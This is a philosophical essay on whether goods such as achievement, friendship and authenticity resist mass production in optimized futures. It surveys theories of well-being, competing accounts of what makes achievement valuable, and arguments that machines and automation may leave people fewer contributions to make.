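# Can achievement, friendship and authenticity be mass produced? Goods that resist scaling in optimized futures

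## What would it mean to mass produce the good life?

Philosophers who write about the long-term future sometimes ask what a civilisation with vast resources ought to do with them. Some answers amount to mass production. The civilisation would find the life or experience that yields the most value for the resources it uses, then make as many copies as the available matter and energy allow. An optimized future is one arranged to contain as much value, by some measure, as its resources permit. Whether such a future would be worth having depends a good deal on what makes a life go well. Pleasure seems fairly well suited to mass production, but achievement, friendship and authenticity seem less so, because an achievement appears to need difficulty, a friendship is with a particular person, and an authentic life is guided by a person's own values and choices.

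### The copying recipe

Optimizing the future means choosing a measure of value, finding whatever scores highest on it per unit of resources, and copying it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, explains why this follows if each parcel of matter and energy adds to the value of the world independently of the others. Some arrangement of resources must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and repeating it as often as possible would create the best possible future. The essay doesn't specify the arrangement, which could be a whole planet with a long history or a moment of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube.

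To illustrate the recipe, suppose a planner has 1,200 units of resources and can create two kinds of life. A full life, with friends, projects and setbacks, has a welfare of 90 and uses 60 units. A simple life of steady contentment has a welfare of 20 and uses 4.

| Kind of life | Welfare | Cost | Welfare per unit of cost | Lives from 1,200 units | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 20 | 1,800 |
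| Simple | 20 | 4 | 5 | 300 | 6,000 |

The planner should choose the simple life, even though the full life is far better for whoever lives it. Each full life uses the resources of fifteen simple lives, so each one the planner adds lowers the total by 210.

This verdict assumes the total view, on which one world is better than another when it has a greater sum of well-being. The survey article *Population Ethics* discusses the total view alongside several rivals, some of which would change the planner's choice. The average view ranks worlds by their average well-being, so full lives win, and twenty of them are no better than one. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some baseline. With a baseline of 16, a full life counts for 74 and a simple life for 4, so the totals become 1,480 and 1,200 and full lives win again. But a planner who adopts a critical level is still following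 the recipe, now to produce full lives instead of simple ones.

The sum also doesn't depend on whether the 300 simple lives differ from one another. If one design scores even slightly higher than the rest, the planner should use it 300 times. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proves from two widely shared principles that most standard theories favour such a monoculture, a world of identical or nearly identical lives.

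All this would remain theoretical with biological people, because nobody can make an exact copy of a human being. Digital minds would make it practical, because they run on computers and anyone with the hardware could copy them exactly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list ways such minds might get more well-being than humans do from the same resources, beginning with how few resources they might need to reproduce and live. In their illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Whether conscious digital minds will ever exist is uncertain. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle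 and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably drew too heavily on people who already took the idea seriously.

The standard example of a mass-produced good is hedonium. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, for computing matter optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Shulman was working out what follows for people who want to maximise pleasure minus pain across the universe. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run minds on much less energy than nervous systems need. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, the pleasures of every human and animal would be a rounding error in the total. (The same goes for "dolorium",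 the equivalent for pain, so the sign of the total depends on how much of each the civilisation makes.)

Efficiency also shapes what hedonium would be like. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an AI whose only final goal is pleasure and which therefore leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. Whatever remained could hardly have a friend or finish a project, because it could not remember the friend or plan the project. The most efficient way to make pleasure may therefore remove the capacities that other goods depend on, so it matters a great deal whether those other goods count.

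### Which goods count

Theories of well-being are about what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* has an example that distinguishes these theories from one another. An amateur detective spends the last five years of her life trying to find out what happened to a missing child, and dies mistakenly believing that she has made the crucial discovery.

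According to hedonism, well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. The detective's mistake then takes nothing from her life, because her pleasures were exactly what they would have been had she succeeded. On this theory, achievement, friendship and authenticity matter only for how they feel and the further pleasures they bring, so a perfect illusion of them would be just as good. Many people find this hard to accept. Their resistance is usually illustrated with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences, such as those of writing a great novel, while nothing of the kind took place. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against treating this as a refutation. It notes that hedonists can reply that pleasure itself explains why people hold such intuitions, since those who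 value activities for their own sake tend to enjoy them more.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The detective wanted to solve the case, not just to feel as if she had, so her life went worse than she thought. On this view, the three goods benefit the people who want them, so a manufacturer could avoid having to supply them by making minds with desires that are easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some desire theorists refuse to count such odd preferences, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this restriction would help much, since a designer could give digital minds ordinary desires for love and achievement and satisfy close analogues of them in virtual reality.

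According to objective list theories, several things are good for a person in themselves, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Hooker's list has pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and the detective missed out on two of these. Authenticity seldom appears on such lists under that name. The closest item is autonomy, which for Hooker requires a range of important options, choices that reflect one's own value judgements, and at least some thought about those judgements. A person does not have autonomy if someone else controls their value judgements, which is a difficulty for anyone who plans to design a life from scratch.

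Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising central human capacities. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, separates the question of which things are good from the question of what makes them good. Given this distinction, a perfectionist may recognise as many good things as a list theorist does, while giving the same reason why each is good. Achievement fits this theory easily, particularly on Gwen Bradford's account of it as a difficult process that competently brings about some outcome. Friendship and self-direction fit if affection and practical reasoning are among the central capacities.

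Thomas Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* (2011) gives a well-known list of goods: pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. Hurka allows that there may be more. For him, someone who climbs Everest has a good that someone with a flawless illusion of the climb lacks. Friendship has a less secure place on the list. On Richard Kraut's reading, in a long review of the book, Hurka values friendship because it brings together the other goods: friends give each other pleasure, know each other well, take on long projects together and are at their least selfish with each other. If friendship had no other value, a supplier who could deliver as much of those goods by other means would have left nothing out. Kraut objects that a person could have all of them in abundance and still be lonely, and that it would be odd to tell such a person that nothing was missing. This seems right. Hooker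 reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a life already rich in achievement gains little from one more achievement but enormously from a first friend, which would be strange if friendship were only another kind of achievement.

The choice among these theories can reverse the planner's decision. *No Easy Eutopia* contrasts a future full of blissful "happiness machines", which have no meaningful autonomy or growth, with one full of striving, understanding and social connection. On an objective list theory, the first future may lose almost everything of value, while on hedonism, the second may waste resources on a tremendous scale. In the invented example, if the planner adopts a plural measure, the simple life might score 4 instead of 20 because it has no friends or projects. The 300 simple lives would then total 1,200 and the twenty full lives would still total 1,800, so the planner would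 make full lives. These may well be twenty copies of the same life, because adding achievement and friendship to the list changes which life the planner copies but doesn't by itself stop the copying.

### Production, substitution and repetition

Resistance to the recipe has to come from somewhere else, and the phrase "cannot be mass produced" covers three different claims about a good.

The production claim is that nobody can bring the good about on another person's behalf. A sponsor can pay for a marathon runner's coach and shoes, and could have the runner driven to the finishing line, but cannot run the race for them. Yet an organiser who wants as many finishers as possible loses nothing if one entrant replaces another, and the thousandth finisher may gain as much as the tenth. The production claim therefore still allows a planner to increase the number of finishers by creating many people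 who like running, building the roads, and letting them run. Autonomy is harder to produce this way, because a planner who instils people's preferences may already have interfered with their autonomy.

According to the substitution claim, one instance of a good cannot stand in for another. Parents whose child dies may have another child. They were able to produce both children, and the second child's life is worth no less than the first's, but the second child does not make up for the loss of the first. This is a strong objection to replacing people who already exist, or the friends they already have, but a much weaker objection to a planner choosing among populations whose members do not exist yet, since there is nobody to replace.

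The repetition claim is that further instances of a good add less value. *The Saturation View* gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, whose replicas seem to matter less the more of them there are. Any competent workshop can cast a replica for any customer, and one replica will do as well as another, but the thousandth still adds less to the world than the tenth did. Of the three claims, this one most directly undermines the planner's arithmetic, which multiplied 20 by 300 without a discount. If each further copy of the simple life added 1% less than the one before, 300 copies would add up to about 1,900 instead of 6,000, and no number of copies could bring the total above 2,000.

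A weaker version of the repetition claim does no such damage. Hooker's point about the first friend concerns diminishing returns within one life, and someone who holds the total view can easily accept it. It gives the planner a reason to design a balanced life with some of everything in it. The planner can then copy that life as before. The recipe is in trouble only if the extra copies add less to the world even though each is just as good for the person who lives it.

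Separating the claims helps in judging actual proposals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to a few constituents, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction, which a designer could reassemble in the most efficient form. In their account, digital minds might then keep up more and deeper friendships than humans can, for far longer. If this worked, it would be a good answer to the production claim. But a person who has lost a friend could still reasonably turn down the efficient replacement, and it would still be unclear whether the billionth such friendship adds as much to the world as the first.

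## What makes an achievement valuable, and must it be difficult?

A designer could try to break achievement down into its constituents, as with friendship, but one of them seems to be difficulty, which designers normally try to remove. If achievement requires difficulty, it would be impossible in a future where everything was easy. Philosophers came to the question late. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that Roderick Chisholm's 1968 summary of what Western philosophers had thought intrinsically valuable included pleasure, love, knowledge and beauty but not achievement. The book under review, Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), now gives the fullest account, and most of the later debate consists of attempts to repair or replace it.

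### Effort and competence

Bradford, in *Featured Philosop-her*, a 2016 summary of the book for a blog series, begins with how miscellaneous achievements are: running a marathon, writing a novel, baking a perfect soufflé, growing a bonsai. Each is a process that ends in a product. An obvious guess is that the achievement is worth whatever the product is worth, which fits a cure for cancer well enough. But being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, and climbing Everest is still a great achievement. A passenger who goes up by helicopter ends in exactly the same place and has achieved nothing. (The pilot is another matter. Bradford, in *Failure*, a later paper, notes that flying a helicopter up Everest is incredibly difficult and that Didier Delsalle managed it in 2005.)

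Even if the climb itself is the product, Bradford argues, as Hirji (2018) reports in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, that anyone who tries to explain why it is worth more than the flight will end up pointing to the tenacity, strength or courage it took, and so to its difficulty. Bradford also compares two novelists in a passage that Hassan (2015) quotes in full in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*. Smith has the usual ups and downs while writing his novel. Jones writes one that is just as good, but while he is working on it his house burns down with months of work inside, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from depression. Bradford expects readers to agree that Jones has achieved more. Since the books are equally good, the difference must come from the difficulty.

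In this account, difficulty is effort. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it is one for a person with only one arm. Difficulty is different from complexity. Von Kriegstein reports Bradford's observation that a conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for some minutes is simple but hard. Bradford counts only effort above some level of intensity. Otherwise, if watching television took 1 unit of effort an hour and climbing took 40, 500 hours of television would be more difficult than ten hours of climbing, by 500 units to 400. With the level set at 10 units an hour, the television scores nothing and the climb 300. Von Kriegstein likens this to critical-level views in population ethics. The account also requires a minimum total of intense effort, which varies with the kind of activity and is higher for marathons than for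 board games.

Effort isn't enough. In one of Bradford's examples, Charlie, who has never played golf, takes a wild swing facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. This isn't an achievement, however hard Charlie swung. Bradford also requires that the person produce the result competently, which means roughly knowing what one is doing, or more precisely, having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions lead to the result. An achievement can still involve a lot of luck. The development of penicillin did, and so does winning a race against many skilled rivals, but in both cases the people understood what they were doing.

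Bradford, a perfectionist, argues that this combination is good for a person because it exercises two central human capacities, rationality and the will. Competence calls on rationality, and doing something difficult simply is exercising the will intensively. Earlier perfectionists had overlooked the will. Bradford adds that an achievement is an organic unity, a whole that is worth more than its parts would be separately. Someone who held a rock overhead all morning and planned a garden all afternoon would exercise both capacities, but would miss this extra value because the two activities aren't a single process directed at a single outcome. A valuable product, such as a cure, adds value of its own, but an achievement can be valuable without one.

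People seem to seek out difficulty for its own sake. They bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better, and Bradford takes such hobbies to show what people think is worth doing when nothing else is at stake. A hedonist will answer that people enjoy these hobbies. To block that answer, Bradford imagines a utopia where people can have anything at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill. She thinks they would still set themselves challenges. Perhaps they would, but the hedonist can reply that they would be seeking the pleasure of mastering something, which is different from relief from boredom.

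### Trying and succeeding

On Bradford's original account, an expedition that turns back just below the summit may have achieved as much as one that reaches it, since its efforts were just as difficult and competent. Bradford concedes in *Failure* that this is counterintuitive and revises the theory. In the revised version, the function of practical reason is to attain ends. Exercising it is good, and attaining the end is a further good. Bradford also distinguishes failing from not succeeding, because people often aim at one thing rather than another. Suppose Frida runs a marathon aiming to place, and Georgia aims to be at least as fast as last year. If each finishes 564th and Georgia is a minute faster than last year, Georgia has succeeded and Frida has failed, and Frida's failure is bad in itself. If a tornado stops the race just after the start, neither has succeeded or failed.

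How much success matters depends on how the theory weights it against effort. Suppose the effort and competence in a project are worth 10, success adds 2 and failure subtracts 2. A success is then worth 12, an interrupted attempt 10 and a failure 8. If effort and competence are worth only 2, while success adds 10 and failure subtracts 10, the totals are 12, 2 and −8. Bradford leans towards giving effort most of the weight, but admits that none of the considerations is close to decisive. The choice would matter a great deal to a planner, because people who spend their lives on problems they never solve get two thirds of the value of success under the first weighting, but would have done better not to try under the second.

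Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), argues that this trouble over success is a fundamental problem for the perfectionist explanation. Two equally strong candidates apply to the same university in successive years with equally good applications. The first gets in, but the second is rejected because the university has given an unusual number of places to rowers that year. Only the first has achieved something, yet it is hard to believe that one exercised any human capacity more than the other. If the exercise of capacities were all that mattered, their lives would have gone equally well in this respect.

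A perfectionist can accept that conclusion or can say, as Bradford now does, that practical reason has a built-in goal. Von Kriegstein doubts that perfectionists can establish what the goal is without assuming that success is good, and doubts that reaching a goal amounts to exercising a capacity more fully. Bradford's revised theory may escape the second doubt because it counts success as a separate good, not as additional exercise. But the theory then has two basic goods instead of one, which weakens the case that it explains everything on the objective list in the same way. Von Kriegstein also objects more broadly that perfectionists keep adjusting their account of human nature until it yields a list of goods they already believed in, so the match is no evidence for the theory.

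None of this shows that achievement lacks value. Von Kriegstein agrees that, other things being equal, more effort and better practical reasoning make an achievement more valuable. An objective list theorist can put achievement on the list without further argument, although Bradford objects that this doesn't explain why it belongs there.

### Complexity and reach

Hurka is also a perfectionist about achievement but measures it by things other than effort. Hurka's half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), which asks why excellence in games is worth having, treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. Knowing something means having a mind that matches the world, while achieving something means making the world match one's mind, and not by luck. People on Nozick's experience machine are cut off from reality in both ways, because their beliefs about their surroundings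 are false and they never realise any goals.

Hurka offers a simple model of which achievements are best. Each goal a person achieves is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a final goal depends on two intermediate goals, each of which depends on two smaller ones. The four smallest goals are worth 1 each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the final goal 7, for a total of 17, compared with 7 for seven unrelated goals. Another layer of the same kind would bring the total to 49 for fifteen goals. Hurka calls the model artificial, and taken literally, it has odd results. A chain of seven goals, each only a means to the next, would score 28, more than the branching plan. Part of the remedy is Hurka's suggestion that a plan should get little credit for subordinate goals of the same repetitive type and extra credit for variety and precision.

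In his second Uehiro lecture, Hurka (2024) adds that a goal is more worth achieving if it has greater reach, meaning that it involves more times, places and things, and perhaps especially more people. This favours aims that organise a large part of a life, attempts to carry on a tradition for later generations, and joint projects in which each person intends to contribute to what the group is doing. Hurka applies the same measure to knowledge, where he says that the value of extra reach must diminish and have an upper limit. Presumably something similar holds for goals, since otherwise conquerors would have by far the best lives.

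This account explains differently why difficult things tend to be worth doing. A plan with more parts can go wrong in more places and calls for more skills, so complex achievements are usually hard, but their value comes from the complexity. *Event Summary* (Moore, 2024), a report on the lectures, notes that Hurka proposes this in opposition to Bradford, and that a task's difficulty depends on who attempts it while a goal's generality does not. The account correctly ranks climbing Everest above reaching the top by helicopter, since the climber had to accomplish hundreds of connected things and the passenger only had to get in. It explains brute exertion less well. Hurka admits to being unsure why people admire the physical side of weightlifting but not that of pie-eating contests, and Bradford's view accounts for the weightlifter more easily.

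### Pain, luck and ease

In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle (2019) brings together three awkward cases that have driven the argument over effort. A writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under the skin before starting an essay. A treasure hunter follows a dowsing rod across a desert with great effort and finds buried treasure by pure luck. A virtuoso plays a very difficult violin piece with ease.

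The most damaging counterexample to Bradford's account is the virtuoso violinist who performs with ease. Bradford holds that the performance is an achievement relative to violinists in general but not for the virtuoso, for whom it has no value as an achievement. The real achievement, on her view, may have been becoming so good. Hirji replies that if the violinist had injured a wrist just before the concert, the years of practice would have been the same, yet the violinist would have achieved less. Ease can even be part of what makes the performance impressive, because it shows how far the player has developed the skill. Dunkle adds cases that involve no gruelling training, such as a painter with an enjoyable daily routine whose most innovative picture comes more easily than usual. He also points out that, on Bradford's view, a professional cyclist who became good enough to finish the Tour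 of Flanders without strain would get less out of finishing it. Von Kriegstein similarly objects that, on this view, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold is no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour is for a third-grader.

These critics offer different replacements. Hirji still requires competence, but replaces difficulty with the requirement that an achievement test the limit of one of the person's capacities. The will is one capacity among several, along with practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability, and the same activity may be a great achievement of one and a poor achievement of another. Von Kriegstein keeps effort and adds a second kind of difficulty that doesn't depend on the performer, which an activity has if an adult of average abilities would probably fail at it. On this view, the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways. Dunkle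 drops the competence requirement and replaces the performer's own effort with the effort the average competitor would need to do the same thing, compared with the average for things of that kind.

| Case | Bradford | Hirji | Von Kriegstein | Dunkle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay written with capsaicin, equally well | More valuable | More valuable as a feat of will, not as writing | More valuable, through effort | No more valuable, unless most writers do it |
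| Treasure found by dowsing | Not an achievement | Not an achievement | Not an achievement | An achievement if the treasure was unusually hard to find |
| Effortless virtuoso | No achievement value for the player | Valuable if the piece tests the player's skill | Valuable, since most adults would fail | Valuable if the piece would cost the average violinist unusual effort |

Bradford gives two replies to the capsaicin case. Achievement is only one good, so a writer usually has better reasons to avoid the pain, and pain usually makes people work less competently. But someone might write just as well in pain, and then Bradford's account does imply that the injection makes the essay a more valuable achievement. Hassan explains what seems wrong with this by separating difficulty that belongs to a task from difficulty that merely gets in its way. Weightlifters who want a greater challenge add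 weight to the bar rather than numb their fingers. The distinction is sound, and it also weakens Bradford's original case for valuing effort, because a house fire and a dead dog are not part of writing a novel. If Jones deserves more credit than Smith, it may be for holding up under misfortune rather than for the book.

Hirji develops the point with a story adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling, freedom and time, and writes classics, while Judith gets housework, ridicule and a forced marriage, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's account, if Judith struggled more, her achievement has greater essential value than William's. It also has greater essential value than it would have had if nobody had hindered her and she had written far better poems. Bradford can reply that producing anything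 at all in such conditions was remarkable. That is true, but as Hirji says, it was a different kind of achievement, and it took the place of the one Judith was capable of as a poet. Hirji doesn't think von Kriegstein's second kind of difficulty helps. If the standard is what an average adult could do, William's advantages count in his favour as much as his talent does. If the standard is what an average adult could do in Judith's position, her oppression again makes her achievement better.

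Dunkle faces a version of this problem in the case of Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand and became one of the greatest jazz guitarists. Dunkle holds that the injury did not make the music a greater achievement, and that it would be condescending to say it did. But he thinks relearning the guitar was a greater achievement, because Reinhardt had few if any models to follow. This is persuasive about Reinhardt, but it depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, which Dunkle leaves for another paper.

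Only Dunkle counts the treasure hunter's find as a valuable achievement regardless of how it was made. If the average hunter puts 100 hours of hard work into finding an average treasure and would need 400 to find this one, then on Dunkle's view the extra 300 hours make the find a valuable achievement, whether the finder searched with a dowsing rod for a year or came across the chest by chance on the first morning. Dunkle defends this with the example of Jack, an ordinary baseball player who misjudges a great pitcher's curveball, swings in the wrong place for it, and hits a game-winning home run because the two mistakes cancel out. That does seem to be an achievement. But Jack was using instincts built up over years of play, and the dowser had no comparable skill, so the example supports a lenient competence requirement better than it supports no requirement. Without a competence requirement,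 winning a lottery with unusually long odds also begins to look like an achievement.

Hirji's proposal seems to fit these cases best, mainly because it doesn't rank every achievement on a single scale. But this means Hirji has no overall verdict when a person's will and creativity conflict, as in Judith's life. She also admits that what counts as testing a limit is vague.

### If a pill makes it easy

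Drugs, implants or altered genes might one day make people much more capable, and some critics of enhancement fear this would spoil achievement. Nozick followed the experience machine with a transformation machine, which would turn users into whatever sort of people they wished to be. He suggested that anyone who kept using it would have no limits left to strain against. Michael Sandel argues that the more steroids or genetic changes contribute to a baseball player's home runs, the more the credit shifts from the player to the pharmacist.

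If effort is what matters, a pill can remove a particular achievement. Suppose a set of violin caprices would take a player 60 units of intense effort, and a pill makes them effortless. The player then has no more of an achievement than Bradford's virtuoso. Now suppose a weaker pill only halves the effort that any piece takes. The player can manage at most 80 units, and a certain concerto would normally take 150. With the pill, the caprices take 30 units and are a smaller achievement than before. But the concerto takes 75, so the player can now manage it, and playing it is a greater achievement than playing the caprices was without the pill.

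Running shoes, good teachers and natural talent also reduce effort, and few people think they ruin a marathon. Aspirin relieves a writer's headache, whereas capsaicin causes pain, and it would be strange to refuse an aspirin for the sake of the essay. So it's hard to see what is special about enhancement in itself. The important questions are whether worthwhile harder tasks remain and whether the enhanced person still has to work at them. Nozick's machine is worrying because a person could use it again each time a task became hard.

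Sandel's worry about credit is different, and it depends on what the person knows. An athlete who takes a drug openly, understands roughly what it does and trains accordingly uses it as one means among others, and can be as competent as someone who relies on a coach. If a trainer slips the drug into the athlete's tea, the athlete is mistaken about why the training is working, and on Bradford's account that may be enough to spoil the achievement. Sometimes the achievement may belong to a group that includes the drug's developers, as a championship belongs to a team, but that would not make it worthless.

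The other accounts are mostly friendlier to enhancement. A gifted but distractible violinist who takes something to improve concentration may be able to test the limits of a talent that would otherwise be wasted, which is what Hirji asks for. An enhanced person can do more things at which the average adult would fail, so achievements that are difficult in von Kriegstein's second sense become more common. On Dunkle's account, a pill that only one violinist takes barely changes the value of the performance, since the average competitor would still have to struggle, but if every violinist takes it, the value falls for all of them.

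### What a designer could supply

A designer can build the mountain, train the climbers and improve their lungs, but for Bradford, Hirji, von Kriegstein and Hurka, reaching the summit is an achievement only if the climbers get there through their own competence. This limits how far the designer can guarantee success, because if hidden machinery carried every expedition to the summit whatever its members did, their competence would not explain their success. Open help is compatible with achievement as long as it leaves the climbers something to do.

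Bradford's account makes achievement surprisingly easy to produce. Since effort counts and talent does not, Hirji notes, a third-grader's solution to a simple equation might be no less an achievement than a mathematician's new proof. Hirji finds this admirably egalitarian up to a point. But a planner who wanted the most achievement from the fewest resources could create minds of very modest ability and give them sums that they found excruciating. Hirji's own account may allow the same strategy, because a mind with small capacities reaches its limits quickly. On that account, though, the planner could do something better for people with large capacities, by providing the education, time and freedom that Judith lacked. Under von Kriegstein's second kind of difficulty, the struggling minds would lose a share of the credit, since any average adult could do their sums. Very talented minds would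 receive that share even without effort, if they succeeded where most adults fail.

Hurka's measure is harder to satisfy with few resources. It requires minds that can keep a long and varied plan in view, and a world in which people's projects extend over years and involve one another. This is closer to the full lives in the planner's example than to the simple ones. The designer would need to add enough complexity for people to have something to organise, but not hardship.

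Copying a successful life would not obviously reduce the value of its achievements on any of these four accounts. Dunkle's account differs because it requires an achievement to outdo what others do. If a planner made a million copies of a champion and had them all perform the same feat, that feat would become average. People of the past would still count in the comparison, but enough copies would far outnumber them. Each copy could try to beat its own record, as Dunkle imagines Usain Bolt doing after every other sprinter has given up, but the feat that made the champion worth copying would no longer be much of an achievement for any of them.

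## If machines can do everything better, what is left to achieve?

A machine that outperforms every champion need not spoil what people achieve. Helicopters have not made climbing Everest less of a feat. But suppose a rescue party climbs all night to reach an injured walker, only to find that a drone has already carried the walker down. The climb may still have been an achievement, but it didn't help the walker.

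Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, calls what the rescuers missed a contribution, which is an achievement that leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been. Someone who helps a nephew with his homework helps bring about a good result, but the help is not a contribution if the nephew would have worked it out just as quickly and easily alone. Machines might therefore leave people able to achieve as much as ever but remove most of the good their achievements do.

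How bad that would be depends on how much contributions matter. Dietz imagines an entrepreneur whose yogurt brand becomes very popular, although her customers would have been just as well off with another yogurt. She wakes up one night and wonders what her career has been for. Dietz finds her doubt perfectly sensible, even if she had only ever cared about success. Hedonists and desire theorists will disagree, but Dietz points out that they could still think contributions make a life meaningful without making it go better for the person living it. It is easy to believe that the entrepreneur's life would have been better if her product had done some good, but her doubts seem to be poor evidence of how much better.

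### Too easy, too good or too late

Dietz distinguishes three ways in which people in general might run out of contributions to make.

Things might become too easy. In Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a boulder up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Dietz imagines that the gods relent, so the next time the boulder reaches the top, it will stay there and become part of a temple. But the gods have also summoned Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus's labour now leads to something, but the temple would be built even if he stopped, and his work saves Heracles little effort. If machines could do all the work that people do, everyone would be in Sisyphus's position.

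Achievement might also become harder because things are already so good. Sisyphus's next job is to look after the garden of Zeus's estate, which has no weeds to dig up and no bare patch to plant. Dietz argues that helping people gets harder as their lives improve. Economic studies suggest that each doubling of income raises reported life satisfaction by the same amount. If so, an extra $500 a year for someone living on $500 does as much good as an extra $100,000 for someone living on $100,000, and an altruist needs 200 times the money to help the richer person equally. Some problems, such as smallpox, are also solved permanently, so nobody can solve them again. Dietz was writing during the COVID-19 pandemic and knew that steady improvement might sound ridiculous, but the argument only requires the long-run trend to continue.

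People might also come too late to achieve something because others have already done it. Alexander the Great supposedly wept because he had no more worlds to conquer, and other projects may also be finite. Physicists might discover all the fundamental laws and leave only details to their successors. John Stuart Mill was tormented by the thought that composers would use up the beautiful combinations of notes. His worry was at least premature, since most of the music people now listen to was written after his time. Dietz concedes that the evidence for this problem is more speculative than for the other two, especially in art.

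People could lose the chance to achieve things in three independent ways: machines could take over their work, there could be nothing left to fix, or there could be no new goals left to pursue. Getting rid of the machines would give people their work back, but it wouldn't create new problems to fix or new goals to pursue.

### Sending Heracles away

An obvious remedy is to bring the problems back, but Dietz finds something futile in this, even leaving aside the harm of, for example, reintroducing a disease. Sisyphus could ask Heracles to leave, or sow weeds to dig up later. Alexander could return his conquests and start again. On a larger scale, people could ban the machines that threaten their jobs, slow down improvements in well-being, or destroy the records of old discoveries so that somebody can make them again.

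It is surprisingly hard to say why Sisyphus doesn't benefit from dismissing Heracles and then doing the work himself. Once Heracles is gone, the temple does depend on Sisyphus. Perhaps the dismissal was itself a harm that cancels out the later good, but if Sisyphus was sure to get the boulder up by himself, it made nothing worse. Dietz proposes a holistic explanation instead: a person's well-being depends on the difference that all of their actions make together, not on the sum of the differences that each action makes separately.

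| Case | Outcome if Sisyphus had done nothing | Actual outcome | Difference Sisyphus makes | Difference everyone makes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles stays, Sisyphus pushes anyway | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sisyphus sends Heracles away, then pushes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Athena sends Heracles away, Sisyphus pushes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If Sisyphus sends Heracles away himself, his life as a whole makes no difference, because Heracles would have built the temple if Sisyphus had done nothing. But Athena might send Heracles away as a favour. Dietz accepts that Sisyphus would then make a difference, but still thinks the favour would not really solve the problem. He therefore extends the holism from the person to the world. On this view, the value that contributions add to the world depends on the difference all agents make together. Athena's favour adds nothing, because the temple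 would be built with or without it.

The first part is persuasive because it explains why a firefighter who lights fires to put them out deserves no credit, even if nobody gets hurt. The second part is harder to accept. Athena's favour apparently makes Sisyphus's life better and nobody else's worse, so anyone who judges worlds by the well-being of the people in them should welcome it, but Dietz has to hold that the world is no better. He calls the proposal ambitious and leaves open how the collective difference might interact with the difficulty of what each agent does. He also thinks the shortage of contributions is relevant to how much a very long future is worth.

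### Sharing a job with a machine

Long before machines can do everything, people will work alongside machines that do some of it. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) assess an achievement by the value of what the person produces, how significant a part the person played in producing it other than by luck, how much the person put into it, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three in such jobs.

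Danaher and Nyholm's main illustration is a car factory. Engineers may design a car for machines to build, mechanics may keep the machines running, or an algorithm may design the car and leave people to assemble it. They compare the mechanics to a touring musician's road crew, who make the show possible but don't perform in it. The assemblers lose the chance to be creative, like warehouse workers who follow a route that software has planned. The designers have the best chance of achievement, but few people get such jobs. Even designers can lose that chance if they build a system that learns for itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, played moves that surprised its programmers, who could hardly take credit for them.

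People often find that labour-saving technology makes them work harder. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers or plan a route, but may drive longer to earn a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort doesn't make an achievement greater if the effort is arbitrary or goes into something less valuable. That seems right, and it fits the earlier judgement about writing essays in pain.

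The comparison with a road crew is less convincing, because it assumes that the worker would otherwise have been on stage. Many factory jobs consisted of tightening the same few bolts all day, and a mechanic who keeps a complicated plant running may well achieve more. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that the theory of achievement gaps has critics, such as Tigard, and supporters who want to extend it. Knell and Rüther, for instance, argue that automation takes away opportunities to strive as well as to achieve.

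A more common reply is that people can find meaning outside their jobs. Danaher has argued elsewhere that work is bad for most people and that leisure could supply the same goods in a better form. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life would be meaningless without hunting, and would have been wrong. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who gave up hunting still needed farmers, builders and midwives. Their descendants had many other ways to contribute, whereas nobody needs anyone's work in the situation that Dietz describes.

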